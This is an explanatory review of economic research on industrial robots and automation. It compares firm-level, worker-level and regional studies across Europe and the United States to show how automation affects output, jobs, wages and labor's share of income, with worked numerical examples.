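In *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025) studied a setting closer to an experiment, an EU-backed program in Finland that gives small manufacturers cash toward new machinery, including robots and computer-controlled cutting machines. A typical grant is €80,000 and covers 15% to 35% of the cost. Officials reject about 15% of applications, sometimes because the local budget has run out or the firm missed a deadline.

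The researchers compared 1,885 winners with 146 losers, using records from 1994 to 2018. Every firm had planned to invest, which removes one large difference between adopters and other firms. To compare firms with similar reviews, the researchers used software to estimate each firm's chance of winning from the officials' written evaluations. For example, one firm that wanted a laser cutter won and another that wanted an engraving machine lost, though both had an estimated 94% chance.

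| Winners compared with losers | Effect |
|---|---|
| Spending on machinery, first three years | about +€100,000 |
| Employment | +23% |
| Revenue | about +30% |
| Revenue per worker | no detectable change |
| Average wage | no detectable change |
| Labor costs as a share of revenue | no detectable change |
| Workers' average education | no detectable change |

Comparing successful with unsuccessful applicants gives a wage effect of −4.8%, but the estimate is imprecise (standard error 3.6%) because only 146 applicants were unsuccessful. Comparing successful applicants with similar firms that had never applied gives an effect of +0.3% (standard error 0.3%), so a large effect on wages is unlikely.

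The Finnish result is limited evidence on pass-through, though, because revenue per worker didn't rise, so there was no productivity gain to share. Total profits did rise, by a little over €1,000 per worker a year. Existing employees of the winning firms earned about €500 more around the time of the application, either because they worked extra hours or because the firm shared some of the grant. Hirvonen and colleagues also point out that unions and employers' associations in Finland negotiate pay for whole industries, so a firm with about 17 employees has little influence over the going wage.

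In their applications, 74% of firms said they wanted to expand and 14% mentioned their workforce. A piston maker bought a robot and a cutting machine to make larger, lighter pistons that its old equipment couldn't produce. One chief executive told the researchers that automation would make sense in a standardized plant with routine work, unions and strikes. Acemoglu and Restrepo give a similar account of the canneries, where owners mechanized partly to avoid relying on workers with bargaining power.

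About 15% of the firms' employees had a college degree, and 70% were production workers such as welders and machinists. Neither share changed as the firms grew, so most of the new jobs went to people without degrees. But the few firms that specifically set out to automate started to need more skilled workers.

An earlier version of the study, *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (2022), presented these results as evidence about advanced technologies in general. The more cautious revision describes the grants as paying for modest upgrades at firms that make specialized goods in small batches, and says the results may differ for mass production.

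### What the studies agree on

| Comparison | Output | Productivity | Employment | Average wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, robot adopters | almost +25% | small gain, only at exporters | about +10% | no significant change | down 5 to 7 points |
| France, robot importers | +26% | +6% | +11% | not reported | not reported |
| France, firms more exposed to robots | no clear change | up, but doubtful | down | not reported | no clear change |
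| Finland, grant winners | about +30% | no change | +23% | no change | no change |

The labor shares aren't directly comparable, because the Spanish and Finnish figures are labor costs as a share of all output or revenue, while the French figure is a share of what remains after subtracting materials.

Firms that acquire robots or other new machines usually expand and hire. Jay Dixon, Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu used Canadian customs records and found that employment rose at firms that invested in robots. Like the Spanish study, theirs does not rely on an outside event that pushed some firms to adopt robots, so growing demand for the firms' products could explain part of the increase.

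Philippe Aghion and colleagues did have such a source of variation. They used the same French company records as Bonfiglioli and colleagues and found that automation raised employment, but they measured automation by spending on industrial equipment of all kinds. Bonfiglioli and colleagues think this broader measure explains the disagreement, since a new conveyor or press is more likely to need an operator than to replace one. When they widened their own definition from robots to all machines for lifting, handling and welding, the estimated job losses shrank by about half and were no longer statistically significant.

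Daron Acemoglu and colleagues analyzed a 2019 Census Bureau survey of American firms and found that about 2% used robots, but those firms employed about 15% of workers. Robots were therefore concentrated in large firms, but a single survey can't show what happened to pay after a firm installed them.

The studies agree least about productivity. At Spanish firms that adopted robots, output per worker rose about 12%, while total factor productivity, which also accounts for equipment and materials, rose only slightly and only at exporters. Much of the gain in output per worker therefore came from giving workers more equipment and materials. *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider 2026), a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Economic Surveys*, combines the estimates. Combining studies reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias they share, such as the tendency of firms that are already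 growing to buy robots.

### Why the average wage can mislead

Neither of the two studies that report average wages finds that they changed. Some workers at those firms may still have got raises, because the average also changes when people join or leave. Replacing assemblers with engineers raises the average even if nobody gets a raise. A firm that is hiring quickly can give its existing workers raises and still see its average wage fall, if the new workers are paid less.

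Average pay can fall at a firm that adopts robots even when every existing employee gets a raise. For example, a factory might employ 80 operators at $20 an hour and 20 technicians at $35, for an average of $23. It installs robots, wins new orders, gives all 100 employees a 5% raise and hires 30 inexperienced operators at $16. Average pay falls 3%, to $22.27.

Both Spain and Finland had this kind of growth. The new hires at the Finnish firms had somewhat less experience, and about half of them did not come from another job, so average pay might not show a small raise for existing staff. In Spain, the share of employees in manufacturing jobs barely changed, so a large change in the mix of jobs is unlikely. But the Spanish figures don't follow individual workers, and average pay also falls if more people work part-time.

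The French results suggest the opposite. The labor share is average pay divided by value added per worker, so if exposure to robots left it unchanged, average pay must have changed roughly in proportion to value added per worker. Firms may have passed much of their productivity gains on to workers, or they may have employed fewer production workers and more engineers and managers, which is how Bonfiglioli and colleagues explain the steady labor share. Their data show a slight shift toward highly skilled staff, but the estimate is too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

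Researchers in the Netherlands and Denmark have studied automation using records that follow the same workers over time, which lets them separate raises from changes in who works at the firm. The Spanish and Finnish studies are better evidence about a firm's labor costs, which rose more slowly than output in Spain and about as fast as revenue in Finland.

### When higher wages lead to robots

High pay can also lead firms to adopt robots. In the French model, firms automate more when labor becomes more expensive relative to machines. If high-wage firms buy robots for this reason, adopters will pay more than other firms even if the robots did not raise pay.

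Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, tested this using the minimum wage, which raises pay for reasons unrelated to any one factory's success. They linked robot import records to Census Bureau data on American factories from 1992 to 2021. Their preferred method compares similar firms on either side of a state border, where demand and local conditions are much alike but the minimum wage differs.

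A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8% relative to the average rate. Adoption is uncommon, so the absolute change is small. If 50 in every 10,000 factories would otherwise have adopted robots, about 54 would do so after the increase. The effect is too small to suggest that a higher minimum wage generally causes factories to replace their workers, but it shows that some factories respond to labor costs.

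After Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, the factories most likely to respond by buying robots were those with many manual workers doing simple, routine tasks, according to research described by Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't measure what happened to displaced workers, so their estimate can't show whether low-paid workers as a group gained or lost.

The Spanish survey offers less support for the idea that high labor costs lead firms to adopt robots. Among firms of similar size, productivity and skill, those with higher average pay were no more likely to adopt robots, and in one regression they were less likely. Average pay is a crude measure of what a firm pays for the tasks a robot could do, because it is higher at firms with more engineers and other staff whom robots can't replace. The minimum wage is a more direct test because it raises the cost of low-paid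 work.

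## Which workers gain and lose inside automating firms

A firm's average wage can stay the same after it installs robots even if its engineers get raises and its welders lose pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model predicts this split, because robots take over the welders' tasks while the firm's growth raises demand for the work that people still do. Economists have tested this with Dutch and Danish records that follow individual workers.

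### Dutch firms that imported robots

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, linked Dutch tax records from 2009 to 2020 with trade data for 46,914 firms, mostly in manufacturing, construction and transportation. They count a firm as an adopter once its total robot imports exceed about €2,500, the median in their data. This threshold is low, because installing and programming a robot can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but other cutoffs gave similar results. Only 218 firms, mostly large ones, counted as adopters, and 6.8% of the workers in the data were at a firm that adopted robots at some point.

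The tax records contain hourly pay but not occupation or schooling, so the researchers took those from government surveys that the same people had answered within the previous ten years. They used three definitions of a worker whose tasks robots directly affect.

| Definition | Who counts | Share of workers at adopters | Share at other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar routine | Manual workers whose jobs score high on routine tasks | 9.2% | 10.5% |
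| Replaceable | Workers whose job title matches something robots do, such as welding or painting | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Low education | Workers with at most ten years of schooling | 18.8% | 35.7% |

Everyone else counts as indirectly affected, a group that includes engineers and managers but also many drivers, mechanics and office staff.

Adopters' output grew 14.9% more than that of similar firms, and their hours worked grew 4.3% more, while their labor share fell by 4.6 percentage points. These results are close to those from Spain and France. They imply that adopters' output per hour rose about 10% relative to similar firms, so they had a sizable gain to share.

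### Pay with and without worker fixed effects

To find out who shared in it, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated a regression that, leaving out some controls, is

$$\ln w_{ift} = \beta_1 r_{ft}a_i + \beta_2 r_{ft}(1-a_i) + \delta a_i + \kappa_f + \lambda_{st} + \nu_i + \varepsilon_{ift}$$

Here $w_{ift}$ is the hourly pay of worker $i$ at firm $f$ in year $t$, $r_{ft}$ is 1 once the firm has robots, and $a_i$ is 1 for directly affected workers. The effect of robots on those workers is $\beta_1$, and the effect on everyone else is $\beta_2$. As in the Spanish regression, $\kappa_f$ and $\lambda_{st}$ account for permanent differences between firms and for industry-wide changes in each year. The worker fixed effect $\nu_i$ removes permanent differences between people, so the regression compares each worker's pay with their own earlier pay. The results depend heavily on whether $\nu_i$ is included.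 Figures are in log points, which are roughly percent.

| Change in hourly pay after adoption | Without worker fixed effects | With worker fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar routine workers | −5.4 | −0.8 |
| All other workers | +3.4 | +1.5 |
| Replaceable workers | −6.1 | −1.4 |
| All other workers | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| Low-education workers | −6.9 | −1.3 |
| All other workers | +4.9 | +1.8 |

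The estimated gains shrink by about half and the losses by about four-fifths, although the researchers describe the estimates as shrinking by about half overall. None of the three remaining losses is statistically different from zero at the usual 5% level. The gap between colleagues is more certain. After the robots arrived, the pay of directly affected workers fell 2.3 to 3.4 points behind that of others at the same firm in the same year.

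On this evidence, workers in jobs that robots can do got none of their firm's gain, but they probably didn't take a large cut in hourly pay.

### A pay gap that was there before the robots

The larger losses in the left-hand column mostly reflect which workers the adopting firms already employed. Suppose technicians across an industry earn $30 an hour and welders earn $25. One factory has 90 technicians, whom it pays $33 because it has always hired unusually good ones, and 10 ordinary welders, whom it pays $25. It then buys a robot, and nobody's pay changes.

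Without worker fixed effects, the regression uses one average pay premium, $2.70 an hour, for everyone at this factory before the robot arrives. After the robot arrives, it compares each group's pay with the industry rate plus $2.70, which is $27.70 for welders and $32.70 for technicians. Welders therefore seem to have lost $2.70 an hour and technicians seem to have gained 30 cents. With worker fixed effects, both figures are zero, because each person earns what they earned before.

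Dutch firms that adopted robots resembled this factory. Their workers in jobs that robots don't do had a permanent earning power about 6.5 log points above that of similar workers at other firms. Their blue-collar routine workers were only about 1 point above, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using the example's arithmetic, that 5.4-point difference would make routine workers appear to lose about 4.9 points. Adding worker fixed effects reduced the estimated loss by 4.6 points.

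Dutch adopters showed little sign of replacing their staff with more capable people after adoption, judging by both new hires and people who left. The main distortion in the Netherlands therefore came from how adopters had always hired.

Workers at firms that adopted robots earned €32.09 an hour on average, 36% more than the €23.62 earned by workers at other firms, but most of this gap is not an effect of the robots. Comparing pay at the same firms before and after adoption reduces the difference to 2.5%, and following the same workers reduces it to 1.6%. Output per hour rose about 10%, so the elasticity of pay with respect to productivity is about 0.16, near the top of the usual range for rent sharing. The elasticity is about 0.15 for workers outside routine blue-collar jobs and roughly zero, or slightly negative, for workers in those jobs.

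### Hours, jobs and the short time window

Hourly pay reflects only part of the loss. In estimates with worker fixed effects, hours worked fell about 2.7% for blue-collar routine workers and 1.5% for their colleagues. Total hours at firms that adopted robots still rose, so the extra work went to people the firms hired after installing them. Personal income, which combines pay, hours and employment, rose about 1.5% for indirectly affected workers and fell about 1.5% for directly affected ones. Women and workers aged 55 or older did worse than others.

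Directly affected workers were also about 1.2 percentage points less likely than their coworkers to be employed. Dutch law makes it hard to dismiss people, and Acemoglu and colleagues think this held back layoffs. An American factory could cut jobs faster, so the Dutch figures may understate how much the same robots would reduce employment in the United States.

Pay began to change in the year before adoption, probably because firms were already reorganizing. The main year-by-year estimates stop one year after adoption, so the study provides little evidence about the long run. A welder whose raises are slightly smaller every year would lose much more over a decade than these estimates show.

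### Pay at adopters' competitors

When competitors adopt robots, firms without them shrink. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' adoption lowered such a firm's output by 4.4% and its hours worked by 6%. Yet Acemoglu and colleagues find that average hourly pay at these firms rose. They think this is because adopters were hiring more engineers and other staff whose jobs robots don't do, which pushed up wages for those workers across firms.

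To separate the effect of robots from other changes in Dutch industries, the researchers used the number of robots that the same industries in South Korea and Taiwan had installed five years earlier. By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' adoption raised pay by about 3% for workers outside the blue-collar routine group. For routine workers, the estimate was negative without worker fixed effects and positive with them, but imprecise in both cases. These workers' pay fell behind their colleagues' by nearly 4%, but the data don't show whether competitors' robots lowered it outright.

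The regression for adopters leaves out any raise that competitors also gave, so if robots pushed up engineers' pay across the industry, the 1.5% gain at adopters understates how much engineers benefited.

### What happens to people who leave

Estimates of hourly pay leave out people without a job. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) followed employees of Dutch firms whether or not they stayed in their jobs, and found that automation cost them a total of 9% of one year's earnings over five years.

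The study uses a yearly survey that asks firms how much they paid outside specialists for automation services. These can include self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service as well as factory automation, but the survey doesn't record which technology a firm bought. Some firms do much of their automation spending in a single year, so the researchers looked for spikes, which are years when automation's share of costs was at least three times the firm's average in other years. About 29% of the 35,567 firms had a spike between 2000 and 2016.

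Firms with spikes were adding jobs about two percentage points a year faster than firms without them, so comparing the two groups would have hidden any losses. The researchers instead compared workers at firms that automated with workers at firms that automated at least five years later. All of them had worked for their employer for at least three years, and each was matched with someone in the same sector who had similar earnings beforehand.

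The working paper by Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) put the total loss at 10%, or about €4,000 per worker. Earnings were 1% lower in the year of the spike and 3% lower four years later. Unemployment insurance and other benefits made up only about €600 of the loss. By that fourth year, the leaving rate was 12.5%, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group. Early retirement rose by 0.3 percentage points, from a base of 1.7%.

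Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to days without work, since they found no clear fall in daily pay. But workers spent only about 13 more days without work over the five years, or less than 4% of one year, which can explain less than half of a 10% loss. A drop in daily pay too small to show up clearly in any one year could account for much of the rest. The records don't contain hours per day, so lower daily pay could mean shorter days instead of a lower hourly wage.

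When firms automated, long-serving employees lost earnings and recent hires did not. But in Kline and colleagues' patent study, long-serving employees got the raises and newcomers got almost nothing. One explanation is that a valuable patent makes experienced staff more useful, while a new machine can make their experience with the old process worthless. But firms may have chosen their recent hires with the new machines in mind, in which case the comparison makes automation look better for workers than it is. Spikes in computer purchases caused no loss of earnings, even among long-serving staff.

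A study that follows only the people who keep their jobs misses the losses of those who leave. Suppose a firm of 100 equally paid workers automates. Ninety stay and get a 2% raise, while ten leave, spend some time out of work, and earn 25% less that year. Together, the original 100 workers earn 0.7% less. *The effects of automation on workers' wages* (Madoń, 2024) summarizes work by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, who found a similar split among German workers. Those who kept their jobs at their original plants benefited from automation, while the pay of those who had to change employers fell substantially.

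### Production workers and technicians in Denmark

Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, used Danish records from 1995 to 2015 to study 454 manufacturers that adopted robots. About 70% bought robots in only one year, and they spent around $600,000 on average. He matched each adopter to a firm in the same industry with similar sales and a similar share of payroll going to production workers.

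After adoption, output rose 20% and the total wage bill rose 8%. The wage bill for production workers, such as assemblers and welders, fell 20%, while firms hired more technicians, engineers and researchers. Production workers had received about 40% of the total wage bill before adoption, so their 20% drop alone would have lowered the total by about 8%. For the total to rise 8% instead, the wage bill for all other staff must have grown by about 27%.

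A wage bill is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, so these results don't show that any production worker took a pay cut. Humlum describes firms laying off production workers, which suggests that much of the fall came from lost jobs. His main model assumes that a firm pays the going wage for each occupation, which rules out rent sharing. In that model, production workers in manufacturing lose 5.4% of their real wages and technical workers gain 3.3%. These are estimates for the whole Danish economy, and the 5.4% matches the Dutch figure only by coincidence.

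Age matters as much as occupation in these estimates. The losses fall mainly on older workers, because younger production workers can move into technical jobs, while older ones have less time to benefit from a new career. If nobody had been able to change occupation, production workers' wage loss would have been about eight times larger. Copenhagen Business School's *When companies adopt robots they often grow and hire more people*, which uses newer Danish data up to 2022, also links robots to higher sales.

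### Averages that rise because people leave

Evidence from 20 European countries seems to contradict the Dutch and Danish results. Madoń, at the Polish research institute IBS, compared the median pay of four groups of workers in each industry with the median pay in their country between 2010 and 2018. He used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the effect of advancing technology. Where industries added more robots, manual workers' relative pay rose, in both routine and nonroutine jobs. The relative pay of professionals and others in nonroutine office work did not change. For nonroutine manual workers, the effect was more than twice as large in Eastern Europe as in Western Europe.

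The data don't follow individuals, though, so a group's median pay can rise because of who drops out of it. If five machine operators earn €10, €12, €14, €16 and €18 an hour, the median is €14. If a robot replaces the two lowest-paid operators, the median rises to €16, although nobody has had a raise. In Western Europe the share of routine manual workers did fall as industries added robots, so some of the apparent gain could come from lost jobs. In Eastern Europe their share didn't fall and the effect on their pay was about the same, which is harder to explain this way. Robots there often arrived with new car plants owned by foreign companies, and those plants needed workers.

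### Results by education

None of these studies uses the American category of workers without a four-year degree. The low-education group in the Dutch robot study includes only workers with at most ten years of schooling, so a mechanic with a vocational diploma who services the robots is in the "other workers" group, whose pay rose about 1.8% on average. Many people without a degree are therefore probably in the group that gained, though the estimate doesn't separate them from graduates.

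Bessen and colleagues find larger earnings losses among older workers, workers at smaller firms and those with a middle level of education. Their measure of automation covers offices and shops as well as factories, and software that processes orders or invoices threatens clerks' jobs more than cleaners'.

In Portugal, by contrast, hours rose for less educated and blue-collar workers after firms automated, with no significant change for highly educated ones. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, tracked imports of robots, computer-controlled machine tools, 3D printers and similar equipment from 2004 to 2021, and compared firms that had automated with firms that did so later. Small firms added jobs and large firms cut them. When Tiedtke weighted firms by their hours before automation, total hours fell 17%, so although the typical firm grew, the typical worker was at a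 firm that shrank. Engineers and scientists in large firms lost the most.

| Study | Outcome | Less educated or manual workers | More educated or technical workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, Netherlands | Hourly pay, same people over time | −1.3%, not clearly different from zero | +1.8% |
| Humlum, Denmark | Total pay of each group at the firm | −20% | up |
| Tiedtke, Portugal | Hours at the firm | up | no significant change |
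| Madoń, 20 countries | Group's median pay relative to the country's | up | no change |

The findings differ partly because the studies cover different machines and partly because they measure different outcomes. A computer-controlled lathe can let a less skilled operator do work that used to require a craftsman, while a welding robot replaces the welder. A firm can also hire more manual workers without paying them more, as the Finnish grant winners did, so the increase in hours in Portugal doesn't conflict with flat or falling hourly pay in the Netherlands.

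For the least educated workers, the larger problem may be that they are underrepresented at these firms. In the Dutch data, they made up 19% of workers at firms that adopted robots and 36% at other firms, so relatively few of them would have benefited even if adopters had shared their gains equally.

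## Workers at rival firms and in the wider economy

Most people work for firms that own no robots. When a competitor automates, these firms can lose customers and cut jobs, as Dutch firms did, and factory workers who lose their jobs spend less in local shops. Comparing adopters with their competitors hides these losses, because each job a competitor loses makes the adopter look better. To count the losses, economists compare whole industries or areas instead.

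### France: adopters that grow in industries that shrink

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. They identified robot buyers from a government survey, suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files, so they also included firms that bought from French suppliers. Only 598 firms, about 1%, bought robots, but they employed about 20% of the workforce. The table compares robot buyers with similar firms in the same industry, in log points.

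| Adopters compared with similar firms | Every firm counts equally | Firms count in proportion to their hours |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | +20.4 | +9.4 |
| Hours worked | +10.9 | +5.4 |
| Value added per hour | +9.5 | +4.0, not clearly different from zero |
| Average hourly wage | +0.9 | −0.8, not clearly different from zero |
| Labor share | down 4.3 points | down 2.7 points |

In the first column, wages rose about 0.1% for each 1% of extra value added per hour, much less than the 0.35% in Kline and colleagues' patent study. Acemoglu and colleagues expected a smaller rise because robots take over some of the workers' tasks. The wage gain disappears in the second column, which is a better guide to the typical worker because large firms employ most people.

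Acemoglu and colleagues then measured each firm's exposure to its competitors' robots, based on the industries where it sold its products. For example, a firm that makes 60% of its sales in an industry where robot adopters have 30% of the market, and 40% in an industry where they have 5%, has an exposure of 20% (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%). Each additional 10 percentage points of exposure was associated with a 2.5% fall in a firm's hours.

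Adopters can do well while their industry loses jobs. For example, an industry might have 10,000 workers, 2,000 of them at adopters. In the regression that includes competitors' robots, a firm's own robots raise its hours by 3.5%. The average worker's firm has an exposure of 15.6% to competitors' robots, which lowers its hours by 3.9%. The table is calculated as if all firms were equally exposed.

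| | Adopters | Other firms | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Effect of the firm's own robots | +70 | 0 | +70 |
| Effect of competitors' robots | −78 | −312 | −390 |
| Total change | −8 (−0.4%) | −312 (−3.9%) | −320 (−3.2%) |

The adopters add no jobs but finish 3.5 points ahead of other firms in employment growth, while the industry loses 3.2% of its workers, the same fall that Acemoglu and colleagues estimate for French manufacturing. Their 10.9% figure also compares adopters with similar firms, and it is larger mainly because it weights small and large adopters equally.

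The 3.2% fall is uncertain, and the standard error on the competitor effect means the true fall could be anywhere from about zero to more than 6%. With broader industry categories as controls, the estimated fall is about 1.2%. Comparing industries directly gives falls of 1.4% to 2.9%, none statistically significant at the 5% level. Growing firms are also more likely to buy robots, so competitors may have lost customers to adopters for reasons other than robots. The study doesn't measure pay at the competitors, but in the Netherlands competitors' pay rose on average.

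The evidence on the labor share is stronger. The labor share of French manufacturing fell by 0.93 percentage points over the five years, although it rose at the average firm. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern in the United States. But the French adopters were large firms whose labor shares fell after they bought robots, whereas the superstar account would suggest that their labor shares were low from the start. These firms produce a fifth of the industry's value added, so a 2.7-point fall in their labor shares is enough to lower the total by about half a point.

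### The United States: lower pay where robots arrived

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. They measured how exposed each zone was to robots:

$$E_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci} \times APR_i$$

Here $\ell_{ci}$ is the share of zone $c$'s workers in industry $i$, and $APR_i$ is the number of robots the industry added per thousand workers, adjusted for the growth of its output. Suppose carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and all other industries add 0.5. A zone with 10% of its workers in carmaking has an exposure of 2.45, compared with 0.5 for a zone with none.

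An American industry might buy robots because its unions had won high wages, which would distort the comparison. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each industry's robot adoption from adoption in the same industry in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, and used each commuting zone's mix of industries in 1970, before robots mattered. Between 1970 and 1990, the zones that were later heavily exposed to robots had similar labor-market trends to other zones.

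From 1990 to 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's hourly wages by 0.77% and its employment rate by 0.39 percentage points, relative to other zones. In the example, pay in the carmaking town would fall about 1.5% behind pay in the other town. Each robot reduced its zone's employment by about six jobs. Car factories account for most of the differences in exposure between zones, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar effects when they estimated car factories and other industries separately.

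Only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Construction, shops and personal services also shrank, because people who had lost jobs or pay spent less locally. A study of adopting firms or their competitors would miss these losses.

Workers without a college degree suffered most. Exposure to robots lowered wages up to the 85th percentile of their pay range, while among graduates it clearly lowered wages only in the bottom 15%. Even people with postgraduate degrees didn't gain in exposed zones, whereas engineers and technicians gained in the Dutch and Danish results. The difference may arise because people with postgraduate degrees in a declining town also depend on local spending.

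### Germany: the same factory losses, but more service jobs

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used a similar design to compare 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014, with employment records that cover all employees except civil servants. Counties that specialized in robot-using industries lost manufacturing jobs but gained enough service jobs that robots had no effect on total employment.

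Estimated factory job losses per robot are similar in the two countries. An earlier version of the German study, *German Robots*, estimated a loss of two manufacturing jobs per robot. In the American estimates, a little over two of the six jobs lost per robot were in manufacturing. Outside manufacturing, American zones lost more jobs, while German counties gained enough to offset their factory losses.

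One likely reason is that German manufacturers kept their staff. Dauth and colleagues found that robots didn't raise existing workers' risk of losing their jobs, and that many of these workers moved to a new occupation with the same employer. Young people, however, found fewer openings in manufacturing. Workers who keep their jobs keep spending, which protects local shops and builders, and a school leaver can take a service job more easily than a laid-off 50-year-old welder can. German unions and employment laws may have encouraged firms to retrain people.

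Germany also makes many of the world's robots. Its exports of robot-related equipment per worker were more than six times those of the United States, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, so some German areas gained work from the robots that other countries bought. Nobody has measured how much of the difference each of these reasons explains. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, so the number of robots doesn't explain the difference.

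*German Robots* concluded that robots had raised productivity in Germany but not wages, so the gains may have gone mostly to employers even in the country where employment held up best.

### Slovakia: a test in a country full of car plants

Slovakia makes more cars per person than any other country, so any large effects of robots should be easy to detect there. It had almost no robots in 2004 and about 4.5 per thousand workers by 2022. In *Engines of Change*, Bělín (2026) used social security records of Slovak employment contracts over those years. He compared each worker's earnings with the same person's earlier earnings at the same firm, and used robot installations in eight countries outside Europe to predict installations in Slovak industries.

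Bělín concludes that robots had no economically meaningful effect on wages or job separations. The wage effect was largest for 2011 to 2019, with robots accounting for about 0.8% of workers' pay at the end of that period. Before and after those years, it was too small to distinguish from zero. When he measured exposure with firms' tax credits for research and development instead, the effect for 2011 to 2019 was only 0.05%. In the early years, workers in industries with more robots changed jobs slightly less often and lost jobs slightly more often, but in later years robots had little effect on either.

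The estimates are precise, so they are more informative than an ordinary failure to find an effect. But the robot counts cover whole industries, so a small parts supplier with no robots is counted as just as exposed as a large car plant. The main data also cover yearly earnings, not hourly pay. Following existing workers can't show whether firms hired fewer new ones. Bělín checked hiring with a separate survey and found no consistent fall in jobs, though those estimates are much less precise.

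### Comparing industries across Europe

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour, or roughly 5% over the whole period, and lowered prices. Robots also raised wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that labor's share of output fell, which means wages rose by less than productivity.

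That wage result does not necessarily contradict the American one, because the two studies cover different people. Average pay in an industry can rise because firms share some of their gains with workers, or because they now employ fewer low-paid workers. Average pay in an area also depends on what happens to the people who left the industry and to the shops that served them.

Oleš, Prettner and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Wedge between Wages and Productivity*, study the gap between productivity and pay directly. They use data on up to 14 sectors in 23 European countries from 1995 to 2020 and define the wedge as value added per worker divided by the real wage, which is roughly the inverse of the labor share. Their regression is

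$$100 \times \ln(\text{wedge}) = \beta \ln(\text{robots per worker}) + \text{controls}$$

with separate effects for each sector and country. They estimate $\beta$ at between 0.64 and 0.96, with the higher figures mostly in manufacturing. The estimates are statistically significant and barely change when the controls include imported inputs and the amount of capital per worker.

The link between robots and the wedge between productivity and pay has been called economically meaningful, but it is very small. Doubling the number of robots per worker widens the wedge by only 0.4% to 0.7%, which would lower a sector's labor share from 60% to about 59.7%. Even ten times as many robots per worker would lower the share by little more than one percentage point.

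The evidence that robots cause this effect is weaker than the evidence for the correlation. When the researchers predicted robot use in Europe from robot use in the United States, South Korea and New Zealand, most estimates stayed positive, but several were too imprecise to distinguish from zero and one was negative. These estimates also omit year effects, which would remove trends shared by all countries, so they could partly reflect anything else that widened the wedge while robots were spreading.

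Using logarithms may also make the effect look smaller than it is. The lowest robot counts in the data correspond to about 0.001 of a robot, which seems to stand in for zero. If so, a sector that buys its first robot is recorded as having a thousandfold increase, the same as a sector that goes from one robot to a thousand. Many such trivial changes would pull the estimate toward zero.

### What comparisons between areas can't show

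A regression that compares areas can be written as

$$\Delta \ln w_c = \delta + \beta E_c + \varepsilon_c$$

where $\Delta \ln w_c$ is the growth of real pay in area $c$, $E_c$ is its exposure to robots, and $\delta$ is the growth that all areas have in common. The estimate of $\beta$ shows how much worse exposed areas did than others. Anything that robots did to every area equally is in $\delta$, where nobody can separate it from the rest of the economy's growth.

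Suppose half of a country's workers live in areas exposed to robots, and pay there falls 1.5% relative to pay elsewhere. A regression comparing the two groups of areas gives an effect of −1.5%, whether average pay across the country rises or falls. If robots also make cars and appliances cheaper everywhere, adding 1% to everyone's real pay, then real pay falls 0.5% in the exposed areas and rises 1% in the others, an average gain of 0.25%. If goods get no cheaper and displaced workers look for jobs all over the country, taking 1% off everyone's pay, then real pay falls 2.5% in the exposed areas and 1% in the others, an average loss of 1.75%.

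Lower prices are only one of the effects that reach areas without robots. If robots raise company profits, shareholders in every state receive them and spend part of them. If job losses weaken the economy, the Federal Reserve may lower interest rates, which helps areas without robots as well. Comparisons between industries miss such effects too. French households that pay less for cars can spend more on restaurant meals, which creates jobs outside the industries that bought the robots. Bělín's method also removes any change that affected all Slovak workers in the same year, so if car plants bid up pay throughout the country, his estimates would leave out that increase.

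Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the national effect of robots using a model in which areas trade with each other. They assume that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of a task by 30%. In the model, cheaper goods and shared profits offset a little under half of the local wage loss. One more robot per thousand workers therefore lowers wages by 0.42% nationally, compared with 0.77% locally, and the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.39. They advise treating the national figures with more caution than the local ones, because the national figures depend on how the model links areas together.

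### How much of the national gap robots could explain

Studies of local areas give the most direct evidence on the national gap between productivity and pay. They cover adopters' workers, competitors' workers, people who lost their jobs and the shops where all of them spend money, while studies of firms cover only some of these people and count some of the losses as gains. But getting a national number from a study of areas still requires a model, so the result is best treated as a rough estimate.

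The effect is small because the United States had few robots, about 0.4 per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the 180,000 robots added between 1993 and 2014 lowered wages nationally by about 1% and cost about 420,000 jobs. By EPI's figures, median compensation in 2019 was $23.72 an hour, about $9 less than it would have been had it kept pace with productivity since 1979. One percent of $23.72 is 24 cents, less than 3% of the shortfall. Even if the whole local loss applied nationally, with no benefit from cheaper goods, the loss would be only about 40 cents an hour.

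The European estimates imply an effect of similar size. American robot density rose about three and a half times between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. If the relationship that Oleš and colleagues found held there, this rise would widen the gap between productivity and pay by about 1%.

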